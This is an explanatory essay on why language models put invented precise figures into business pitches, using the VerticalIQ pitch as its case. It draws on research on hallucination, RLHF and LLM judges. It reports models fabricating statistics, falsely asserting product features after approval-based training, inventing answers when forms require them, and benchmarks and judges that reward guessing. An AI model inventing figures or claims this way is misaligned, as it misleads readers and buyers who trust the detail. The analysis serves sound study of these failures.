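Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who fills gaps in the evidence with guesses about motive or method. The guesses may "strengthen a case by improving its coherence", though they can only lower its probability. Figures can cohere in the same way, and VerticalIQ's do. The saving is about 70% of the loss, and the loss fits the misrouting rate and the delay if, as in the earlier rough calculation, an hour costs $50 and all the waiting time is lost:

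loss = tickets × share misrouted × delay × cost per hour

$15 million = 125,000 × 0.40 × 6 hours × $50

In a company of 10,000 people, that is 12.5 tickets a year per employee, which anyone who has worked in an office could believe. But the pitch gives neither the number of tickets nor the hourly cost, so a reader who wants the sum to work can choose any pair that multiplies to $6.25 million. The company would need 250,000 tickets, or 25 per employee, at $25 an hour and 62,500 tickets at $100 an hour, and neither number is obviously wrong. Other pitches that are just as coherent are also easy to write. All the versions below assume 125,000 tickets and $50 an hour.

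| Share misrouted | Delay | Yearly loss | Saving from a 70% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 hours | $15 million | $10.5 million |
| 20% | 12 hours | $15 million | $10.5 million |
| 10% | 6 hours | $3.75 million | $2.6 million |
| 40% | 1 hour | $2.5 million | $1.75 million |

At most one row can describe a given company, and arithmetic alone is not enough to identify it. The first two rows have the same $15 million loss, so confirming that figure would not confirm the 40%.

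It is still worth checking whether a pitch's figures are consistent, because an inconsistency reveals an error or an omission. If the pitch had promised to save $14 million by cutting a $15 million loss by 70%, a reader could tell from those figures alone that at least one was wrong or that some of the saving had to come from elsewhere. Finding the figures consistent is much less informative, because consistent figures are easy to invent.

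How believable the figures seem also depends on which of their consequences a reader works out. Twelve or thirteen tickets per employee sounds ordinary. The same assumptions imply that each employee loses 30 hours a year to misrouted tickets, or nearly four eight-hour days, and many managers would question that. Nobody measured any of these quantities for the pitch, so whether or not readers find it plausible, they are relying on their general impression of office life.

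### Why readers want precise answers

Preferring detail is partly reasonable, because vague answers are often useless. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A narrower estimate would tell the listener more if it were true, but it is less likely to contain the truth. In three studies, people ranked estimates by preference, and their rankings fitted a model that adds the effects of accuracy and informativeness.

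In one question from Yaniv and Foster's *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), participants learned that 159 countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987 and then chose between two estimates of that number, "140–150" and "50–300". The first was preferred by 90% of them, though only the second includes 159.

Their model explains this by measuring an error against the precision that the speaker claimed:

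normalised error = distance from the truth to the middle of the range ÷ width of the range

This ratio is 14 ÷ 10, or 1.4, for "140–150" and 16 ÷ 250, or about 0.06, for "50–300". The wide range is more accurate by this measure, but it is 25 times as wide. A simple version of the model adds a penalty for vagueness, which is the natural logarithm of the width multiplied by a weight, and the listener prefers the estimate with the lower total. The narrow range has the lower total whenever the weight is above about 0.4, so a listener who places only moderate value on informative answers will prefer it.

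The same formula penalises false precision heavily. An estimate of "130–132" members has a normalised error of 14, ten times that of "140–150". So people who know the truth would not forgive every precise mistake, and if helpdesks misroute 10% of tickets, a buyer who found out would have little use for the 40% figure. But a buyer may never find out, or may do so only after paying. Yaniv and Foster point out that speakers get credit for an informative answer immediately, but for a correct one only when the facts are known. Anyone whose reward depends on the first impression therefore has a reason to be too precise.

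People's estimates are too precise. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, the ranges contained it 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the typical participant would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide.

### Precise answers from people who know little

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, found that people become vaguer when they know little, but only up to a point. This makes detail a less reliable sign of knowledge. In their first experiment, 24 psychology students at the University of Haifa answered 40 questions with numerical answers, half of them moderately difficult and half very hard. The students could give an exact number or a range of any width, and their instructions were to be as helpful as possible to a friend, given the limits of what they knew. They then rated their confidence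 in each answer.

The students could have made any answer safe by widening the range, but on the hard questions they often didn't. On average, they were 60% confident in those answers and right 37% of the time. On the moderately difficult questions, they were 71% confident and right 63% of the time. So they were overconfident, especially about the hard questions, but they also knowingly gave answers they had less faith in.

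Ackerman and Goldsmith then estimated how confident each student normally wanted to be before giving an answer, which averaged about 69%. Students' confidence fell below their own standard for 45% of their answers to the hard questions and 27% of their answers to the others. In a second experiment, students first read short texts that contained the answers to half of a set of hard questions. The rates were again 45% for the questions they hadn't read about and 25% for those they had, so the cause was a lack of knowledge rather than some other feature of the questions.

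Ackerman and Goldsmith's explanation is that people try to meet two minimum standards, one for confidence and one for informativeness. People who know enough can find an answer that meets both. When they know too little, any range wide enough to be safe would sound ridiculous, so they tend to give a narrower one and risk being wrong. Saying "don't know" avoids the conflict. When a third group of students had that option, they used it for 45% of the hard questions, and the share of all answers below the students' own standards fell from about 35% to 17%.

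People who write business pitches can seldom say "I don't know". A consultant who wrote that nobody has measured how many tickets go astray would be admitting that the problem may not exist. So even before language models, a writer might include a figure either because they knew it or because a pitch seemed to require one.

### Is it reasonable to prefer an informative guess?

In *Good Guesses*, the philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern (2022) defend people who sacrifice some accuracy. They imagine a student, Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choices, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to New York University. "Yale" is a natural guess about where Latif will go, although it is probably wrong. "Not Yale" has a 62% chance of being right, but it would be a strange answer.

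Dorst and Mandelkern argue that a good guess makes the best trade between the chance of being true and the number of alternatives it excludes. Their formula for the expected value of a guess is:

value = P(the guess is true) × J^(share of possible answers it excludes)

J is a number that increases with how much the speaker cares about being informative. "Yale" excludes three of the four schools, and "Yale or Harvard" excludes two. If J is 4, "Yale" scores 1.07 and "Yale or Harvard" scores 1.36, so the cautious guess is better. If J is 16, the scores are 3.04 and 2.72, so "Yale" is better. Neither choice is irrational. "Not Yale" is never the best guess, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" excludes just as many schools and is more likely to be true.

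In an essay on why people's ranges are too narrow, Dorst and Mandelkern write that people who widened their estimates enough to be nearly always right would say they'd arrive for dinner "between 5 and 8" rather than "5:30ish". The essay also cites a study in which people gave ten ranges, each supposed to be 90% certain, and then estimated that only about six were correct, which suggests they knew they were guessing. One reader objected that this doesn't make narrow ranges rational if people understand the request for 90% certainty and would gain by meeting it. Dorst replied that most such studies don't reward people for meeting it, and that a reward for overall calibration would be easy to exploit. Someone could score a perfect 90% by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one that was certainly wrong.

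On this account, only detail that answers the question has value. "Joe will win, and he's bald" is more specific than "Joe will win", but the added detail is no use to someone who asked about the election. Similarly, a buyer deciding whether misrouting is worth fixing learns a lot from "40%", if it is true, but almost nothing more from "40.3%".

The defence applies when both speaker and listener recognise a guess as a guess. The host who hears "5:30ish" knows to keep the food warm. *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (2025) treats a guess as a compressed summary of what the speaker thinks likely, and its four experiments support a model of how people make and interpret guesses. A listener who hears "Germany will win the World Cup" doesn't conclude that the speaker is certain. But a pitch that gives 40% as the current misrouting rate at company helpdesks reads like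 a finding, and the reader has no cue to treat the figure as a guess. If the writer had no view about misrouting rates, the figure doesn't summarise any belief at all.

### Precise numbers as a sign of confidence

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested whether people take precise numbers as a sign of confidence. In their first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers read answers to geography questions, supposedly given by other people, and rated those who gave more precise answers as more confident. For example, someone who answered "2,611 miles" would seem more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles" (InvestmentNews, *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*). In the second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of goods with help from an audience, then chose which audience members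 would advise them in later rounds. They preferred advisers who had suggested prices like $63 to those who had suggested prices like $60.

These experiments compare precise numbers with round ones, and all of VerticalIQ's figures are round. The results suggest that the pitch would have sounded more confident with a misrouting rate of 41.3%. They don't show how much more confident a pitch sounds with a round number than with no number, which is the more relevant comparison for a pitch that might have said "many tickets".

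The choice of unit has a similar effect. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, told 90 students how long a construction project would take and had them mark the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The dates were 140 days apart when the estimate was "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". The students took the finer unit to mean a more exact estimate.

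The choice of unit also affected which product people chose. Zhang and Schwarz asked 84 people to pick a satellite navigation device for a 90-minute hike over difficult ground. The cheaper device had a battery life of either "up to 2 hours" or "up to 120 minutes", and the more expensive one lasted an hour longer. When battery life was given in hours, 26% trusted the cheaper device enough to choose it, compared with 57% when it was given in minutes.

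### When precision stops working

Zhang and Schwarz explain their results using the philosopher Paul Grice's norms of conversation. Listeners assume that cooperative speakers say what is true and relevant, and are no more precise than their knowledge allows. If so, precision should lose its effect when listeners doubt the speaker's knowledge or honesty.

To test this, they told 128 people that a carmaker would release a new model in "2 years" or "104 weeks". When the source was the company's chief research officer, people expected the launch to be late by 17.6 months if the estimate was in years and by 9.6 months if it was in weeks. When the source was a rumour on a fan website, the figures were 17.4 and 13.8, and the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, a power company promised to end a blackout within "4 days" or "96 hours". The unit affected people's expectations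 when the company had a reputation for being trustworthy, but not when it had repeatedly falsified its financial reports.

The studies are small. In the carmaker experiment, the test of whether the source changed the effect on expected delay fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the test on a second question, how likely the launch was to happen on time, met that threshold. The blackout result was clearer.

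Another experiment in Zhang and Schwarz (2013), *The power of precise numbers*, is closer to the case of machine-written text. In it, 112 people estimated what a DVD drive had cost the shop that sold it. When the retailer gave the price as $30, people guessed that the shop had paid $8.20 less. When the retailer gave it as $29.75, they guessed only $4.70 less. When a computer program supplied the price as an average from three shops, precision made no difference, with guesses $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one.

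Readers may not disregard a language model's decimals the way they disregard that program's. The program calculated an average, so nobody chose how exact to make it. A language model writes whole sentences in the style of a consultant who has chosen each figure for a reason, and readers may respond to that style even if they know a model wrote them. They may also not know, because a generated pitch can reach them in a colleague's email.

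Readers also differ in how they respond to confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score low on a test of reflective thinking take a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while people who score high tend to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation suggests that certainty is justified. It also reports that advisers who made several predictions could seem more expert by varying their confidence across them. The VerticalIQ pitch states every claim with the same confidence, so a reflective reader might rate it lower. Premise 2 therefore describes a common but not universal response.

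### The case for trusting detail

People are usually right to trust detail when it comes from an honest person. In one of Yaniv and Foster's 1997 studies, 44 students answered 42 questions and chose how finely to answer each, for example to the century, the decade or the year. If they had given their best guess at the finest level every time, about 5% of their answers would have been correct. The answers they chose to give at that level were correct 56% of the time, because they mostly kept it for questions they knew something about. Those answers were still wrong almost half the time, but a listener would have been right to treat a finer answer as a sign of greater knowledge.

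Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates made under uncertainty tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures. The number of figures gave information about accuracy beyond what people said about their own confidence. The participants who preferred the adviser who said $63 therefore had some justification.

When people give specific details, they usually have some basis for them. An honest consultant who writes that 40% of tickets go to the wrong team has to have found a log or a survey, or spent years around helpdesks. Without any of these, they would generally write "many". An exact figure is also easier to prove wrong, so a consultant with a reputation to protect has another reason to leave it out unless they can defend it. A client who can't check the figure can therefore reasonably take the consultant's willingness to state it as evidence that it is right.

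This reasoning assumes that a writer who lacks the knowledge will find it hard, or at least uncomfortable, to produce the detail. Ackerman and Goldsmith's students show that this is only partly true of people, who will give a slightly more precise answer than their knowledge supports to avoid giving a useless one. The assumption fails for a dishonest salesman and for a language model, which can supply a percentage as easily as the word "many". The model also has no clients to lose if the percentage is wrong, though the company that sells it might lose some.

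Readers who know that a model wrote the text can allow for this, but that knowledge is easily lost when the text is copied. Suppose a manager copies VerticalIQ's figures into a proposal for the company's finance director. The director knows the manager is careful, and so has good reason to assume that "40% of tickets" came from research. To discount the figure correctly, the director would need to know which sentences came from the model.

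## How a model comes to write figures without a source

Premise 3 is that a language model can write detail without the knowledge that detail normally signals. VerticalIQ's "$10B+" figure for the ITSM market is an example. GPT-4.1 almost certainly produced it from its parameters, since a patent on chatbot vocabulary is unlikely to contain a market estimate. Why it did so depends on what a model learns by predicting text, how developers test and adjust it afterwards, and the instructions in the prompt.

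### A place for a number

Many business pitches have a line for market size, and that line nearly always gives a sum of money. A model trained to predict the next word fragment learns this pattern well because the training text repeats it. After "ITSM market:", a dollar sign is very probable whether or not the model's parameters hold an estimate of that market's size. People who had no estimate presumably left the line out, so the training text contains few pitches with the words "market size unknown".

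A model learns to write a dollar sign more easily than it learns the right number to put after it. The "$10B+" figure was about right, probably because several research firms publish ITSM estimates and other websites repeat them. The 40% misrouting rate has no such support. Published rates vary so widely that the training text is unlikely to have taught the model one answer, but a pitch about misrouted tickets still has a place for a percentage.

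Choosing a number also hides how uncertain the choice was. Suppose the model gives "40%" and "30%" a one-in-five chance each and spreads the rest over other values. Those probabilities may reasonably summarize what the training text supports. But the program picks one value, and the reader sees only "40%". Another run could have produced "30%" in the same confident sentence.

### Why rare facts go wrong

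In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain which facts a model is most likely to get wrong. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. Their theory concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and implies that the model will make errors even if that text contains none.

They compare writing a statement with the easier task of recognising a valid one. Any language model can do the easier task if a program accepts the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors. Apart from some small corrections, they prove that:

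share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × share of test statements misclassified

A model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones can't reliably write true ones. For example, if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no basis for choosing the right date over the 364 wrong ones.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., *Nature*, 2026) contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries. Models rarely get capitals wrong because they appear constantly in the training text, whereas a birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays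 wrong.

The link between facts seen once and facts never seen comes from Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once, Turing's method puts the chance that the next sighting is a new species at about 20%. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training text, that is a sign that many more are missing from it.

The full result subtracts some corrections:

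error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. With 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and a share of 20%, the first two corrections subtract about two percentage points, leaving 18% minus δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

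Invented facts are not inevitable. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, though it predicts text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and abstains from everything else. The theory covers models just after pretraining, and developers can change their behaviour later.

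A misrouting rate is also less arbitrary than a birthday. General knowledge of offices is enough to make 0.1% or 99% look wrong, so the model's guess will probably fall within a range that readers find believable. But if no training document reports the rate for large companies, the model has no basis for narrowing that range, and readers are less likely to notice a wrong figure because its partial knowledge has made the figure plausible.

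Rarity doesn't explain every invented detail. Authors publicise their books and articles, so most references should appear several times in the training text, yet invented references have been a well-known problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The training text may also be wrong. *Innovation* (2026) notes this in describing an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, in which a "fact" is any statement that belongs to the range of source documents, true or not. If sales brochures repeated that 40% of tickets go to the wrong team, a model that copied the claim would not be hallucinating by that definition, even if nobody had measured the rate. VerticalIQ's 40% could have come from such text.

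### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant, and they could use this stage to teach it to leave a gap where it doesn't know a figure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of AI models discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, abstaining is never the better choice, however low the model's confidence. For example, a model that is 20% confident has an expected score of 0.2 points if it answers and zero if it abstains.

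Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold, t, in the question and penalise errors accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so an answer given with 20% confidence has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2. The model should then abstain. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

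| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 20% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Ordinary grading also favours precise guesses over vague answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a student who doesn't know a date and writes "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". The vague answer may well be true, but a marker looking for a date will give it no marks.

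"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

Grading a model only on accuracy can hide how often it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If a right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0 and an error lost 3, o4-mini would average −2.10 and GPT-5-mini −0.46.

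When one sentence in the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question, getting 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Compared with the first run, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Roughly nine in ten of the answers it had previously withheld were therefore wrong.

The same incentives can make a useful safeguard look like a fault. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This lowered its accuracy score from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a one-point penalty.

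Kalai and colleagues show that these tests reward guessing, but their case that the tests cause models to guess is less direct. They argue that developers choose data, methods and models by their test scores. They did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare them. Removing the incentive might not stop models from guessing. When the researchers told four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, all four still guessed so often at penalties of 3 and 9 points that they would have scored better by never answering.

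A pitch also differs from an exam because nobody marks its 40% right or wrong. This argument explains VerticalIQ only if a habit that developers reinforced with factual questions carries over to business writing. That is plausible, because a rater who doesn't check figures is much like a test with no penalty for errors, but the SimpleQA results don't show whether it happens.

### Training for approval

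Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusting the model to produce more of the kind of answers that people rate highly or prefer in comparisons. If raters can't check a claim, they may prefer a confident statement to an honest "I don't know", and the model will then learn to make confident statements.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Machine Bullshit* using a simulated shop. A user asks an AI assistant for a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution. The assistant has a table of product details, while the user can see only the prices. Liang and colleagues varied whether the table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature or gave no information about it. They compared a small language model, Meta's Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction.

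When the table had no information about the feature, the original model claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases, and the trained model did so in 84.5%. Training also reduced how often the model told the user that the feature was unknown, from 62.3% to 9.7% of cases. When the table showed that the feature was absent, false claims that it was present rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Meanwhile, evaluators rated the trained model's answers higher, giving more than 80% of them the top rating.

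Liang and colleagues also counted "unverified claims", which they define as confident assertions without evidence or credible support. These increased by 55.6% in the shop and by much less in two broader sets of questions (about 9.4% for a range of AI assistants and 4.2% for political topics). The category is close to unsupported detail but also includes vague claims, such as their example of a delivery drone that "enables significant reductions in delivery time". So the results show that this training made the model produce more unsupported claims, but not that it made the claims more precise.

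The paper's title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care either way. To apply this to a model, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to an answer as its "internal belief". They then compared these beliefs with what the model told users:

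Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and one near 1 that the two are almost unrelated. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because a strong negative correlation counts as a close relationship. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them.

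*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) provides similar evidence from mathematics problems. It used probes, simple tests applied to a model's internal activity, to compare cases where models invented an answer to an unsolvable problem with cases where they declined. The signal for whether the problem was solvable differed less between these cases than the signal for what the model would say about solvability. Models also declined more often when prompts contained stronger hints that a problem might be unsolvable. So models sometimes invent an answer even when they hold usable information that the problem is unsolvable.

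Frankfurt's idea is about people, and its application to software is disputed. Bergstrom and Ogbunu argue that AI systems have no beliefs in any meaningful sense, so they attribute the bullshit to the designers' intentions. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "soft" bullshit, mere indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. Liang and colleagues reply that a model can be said to have effective beliefs and intentions, judged by how it represents facts and which outcomes it favours.

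The probability a model gives to a multiple-choice answer and the claims it makes in a sales pitch are both outputs, so the gap between them can be measured without deciding whether either counts as a belief. That gap matters to a buyer either way. Whether a model can have beliefs or intentions matters more for assigning blame. If it can't intend anything, responsibility for an invented figure lies with the people who trained it, prompted it or passed on the result.

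The findings of *Machine Bullshit* may not extend to other models or kinds of training. The trained models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the training rewarded users' immediate satisfaction, before they could find out whether the product had the feature. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence that RLHF and related methods reduce hallucinations such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *Machine Bullshit* also used another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, for labelling. The model matched the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, but the humans agreed with one another only slightly (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18). The main result for missing information is firmer than the counts of unverified claims, because Liang and colleagues controlled what the assistant knew.

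### What MK2 asked for

The causes described so far would apply to almost any request. The VerticalIQ pitch also had a two-page prompt, and much of it follows that prompt closely. Xu and colleagues included sample phrases in the prompt, with letters in place of the missing values.

| Wording in MK2's prompt | Content of the VerticalIQ pitch |
|---|---|
| "Y% inefficiency costing $Z" | 40% of tickets misrouted, at a loss of $15 million a year |
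| "X hours wasted weekly" | An average delay of six hours per ticket |
| "reduces A by B%" | A 70% cut in misrouting |
| "$X billion addressable market" | "ITSM market: $10B+" |
| "specific well-known competitors" | ServiceNow Virtual Agent |
| "competitors cannot legally replicate this specific mechanism" | "Patent protection blocks replication" |

The prompt also told GPT-4.1 to write with "the conviction and clarity of a startup founder seeking investment" and to use strong, persuasive language. *Machine Bullshit* found that unverified claims increased by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the assistant had to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with something to sell. A founder who needs money from an investor has a similar conflict of interest, although Liang and colleagues did not test pitches.

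The MK2 prompt called for some restraint. Problems and benefits should "ideally" have numbers, a market size should appear only if "credible and concise", and the whole idea should be bold but grounded in reality. The model could therefore leave figures out, as it did when describing the problem in its pitch for PrivataQuery, a tool for encrypted financial data. But the prompt also required a "validated" problem without supplying anything that could validate one, and it didn't include instructions for cases where the model knew no suitable figure. The final self-check covered whether the product really needed the patent, but not whether the numbers were sound.

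Some of the figures in MK2's ideas may have a source. Materials patents often include strength and friction measurements, so the values for the GearXcel gears may well come from the patent. A software patent is much less likely to contain the yearly cost of misrouted tickets. The same instruction can therefore produce sourced figures for one patent and invented ones for another, and readers can't tell them apart from the wording.

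All three published samples include a market size. The figure is "$2B+" for both PrivataQuery's market, secure analytics, and GearXcel's, the global gear market. Both could be true, since the plus sign covers everything above two billion. But these markets have little in common, and the repetition is what we would expect if the model were filling in a familiar line with a typical value.

The prompt is very probably why VerticalIQ has figures in these particular places, because the match with the sample phrases is too close to be an accident. The prompt can't have supplied the values, since it contained only the placeholders X, Y and Z. It is less clear what GPT-4.1 would have written if it hadn't been asked for figures. The samples from ditlab, which used the same model, contain almost no figures. This suggests that GPT-4.1 doesn't add numbers to every pitch unasked, though the two systems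 also differed in other ways.

Xu and colleagues compared whole prompts by having a language model judge their results, and they report no experiment that isolates the requests for figures. A simple experiment could have GPT-4.1 write ideas for the same 50 patents with the full prompt, with the requests for figures removed, and with those requests kept but the founder's voice removed, then count the figures in each set that don't appear in the patent.

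### When a form requires an answer

The output format alone can have a large effect. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models questions that the material could not answer and changed only the format of the reply. In one set, the models had to describe how people had reacted to a social media post. They saw the post with its 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, so any description of the replies was invented. The models answered in ordinary prose, in a form where every field allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank, or in a form with required fields and no such option.

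| Model | Invented an answer in prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine smaller open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 stated in prose that it had no information but invented an answer every time a form required one, although its knowledge was the same in both cases. Claude Haiku refused to complete the form in all 40 trials and explained why, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. These refusals are honest, but a program expecting a completed form would treat them as failures.

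The type of field also mattered. In a second set of trials, GPT-5.5 had to fill in a form about a customer's support call that nobody had transcribed. It had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented one in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write "no quote available". The Claude models invented nothing about these customers in any format, including Sonnet, which had invented the replies to the social media post in nine out of ten trials. How often a model invents answers to one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to how often it will do so for another kind.

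PBIG's fields are more like the quotation field. They accept any text of up to 300 characters, so "misrouting rate not known" would have fitted. The pressure on GPT-4.1 to produce a percentage came from MK2's instructions and from what a pitch normally contains; the contest did not require one. Usman also found that telling models not to infer people's feelings cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task. When the task had required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of the six models tested.

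Even in plain prose, a question can imply that an answer exists. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about made-up concepts. The models wrongly treated a concept as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. A request to quantify a customer's problem has the same flaw as the question about meaning, because it assumes there is a quantity to report.

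### Current models, with and without search

The best current models are much more likely than earlier ones to leave a question unanswered instead of answering it wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in business, law, health and other fields, measures how often a model that doesn't give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of none. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. In an earlier edition, when GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, the lowest rate was 17%. The highest accuracy has also risen, from 57% to 68%, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

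Claude Fable 5.1 is the most knowledgeable model but not the most cautious. It answers 68% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 46, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and gives a wrong answer in 11% of the cases it doesn't get right, so it gets about 59% of all the questions right and 5% wrong. Carbon's record is more reassuring for a pitch whose figures nobody will check.

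These questions have known answers, but nobody may know the average misrouting rate at large companies. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested twelve leading models on both answerable and unknowable questions. None of them declined an answerable question in 864 trials, so general caution does not explain their abstentions. But fabricated evidence could lead them to commit to an answer to an unknowable question. In pilot runs, an explicit "unknowable" option suppressed this effect.

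That result matters for systems that search the web, because a search supplies evidence of very uneven quality. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that search reduces hallucinations, but a model that has learned to guess may still guess when the search finds nothing. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of their research, adds that some questions have no available answer, however large the model or thorough the search. For example, no search could have found Usman's missing replies, because they did not exist.

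For VerticalIQ, a search would probably have found a published estimate of the ITSM market and a firm to cite for it. But a search for the misrouting rate could easily have returned the irrelevant 14.3% figure for cloud incidents.

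## Why automatic judges can reward unsupported detail

Premise 4 is that selecting outputs by ratings like PBIG's favours unsupported detail. Language models, called LLM judges in this role, now do much of this selecting because few companies can pay experts to read thousands of pitches. Whether an LLM judge favours detail depends on the model. Small models, and some models tuned for judging, often choose the worse of two answers when figures are added to it. Strong general models are mostly unaffected by this, but they often fail to detect that a claim has no support. An output with an invented figure can therefore be selected even when the judge gives the figure no extra credit.

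To compare two pitches, a program puts both into a prompt with a criterion and instructions. The judge then writes a verdict, and often its reasons, by predicting fragments of text, the same process that produced the pitches. Other judges score each text separately, and the program compares the scores. A reward model, which developers mostly use in training, outputs only a number for each text.

Without a search tool, all of these judges can use only the prompt and their parameters. They can detect that "40% of tickets" is more exact than "many tickets", but they can't check the figure against a ticket log.

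### From verdicts to selection

MK2, the team behind VerticalIQ, used Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to judge the results of competing prompts, and kept the winner. The judge's preferences matter a great deal because the winning prompt shapes every idea the system then writes. That prompt asked for problems and benefits in numbers, but it is unknown whether this instruction helped it win.

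Judges also choose among finished texts. In best-of-N selection, a system writes N versions and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Even a mild preference for detail has a large effect if the system keeps only a few of many texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a large batch of pitches contain made-up figures and that the two halves are equally good. Suppose also that scores within each half follow a bell curve, and that made-up figures add half a standard deviation to a pitch's score.

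| Pitches kept | Share of them with made-up figures |
|---|---|
| Best half | 60% |
| Best 5% | 74% |
| Best 1% | 80% |

If the judge gave no bonus for figures, the share would be 50% in every row, and selection would make made-up figures neither more nor less common.

A judge's verdicts can also change the model that writes the ideas. Choi, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *MBA*, introduced MBA-Bench, a benchmark in which models write business ideas from images and market information and a model judge scores them on PBIG's six criteria. They also trained a model with seven billion parameters, MBA-k, to do well on those criteria. For each question, MBA-k wrote four ideas, and a larger model ranked them on each criterion. A program combined the ranks into a reward and calculated how far each idea stood above or below the others:

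advantage = (the idea's reward − the average of the four) ÷ their standard deviation

Training made the model more likely to produce ideas with a positive advantage and less likely to produce ideas with a negative one. If unsupported figures regularly helped an idea beat the three ideas it was compared with, the model would learn to include more of these figures.

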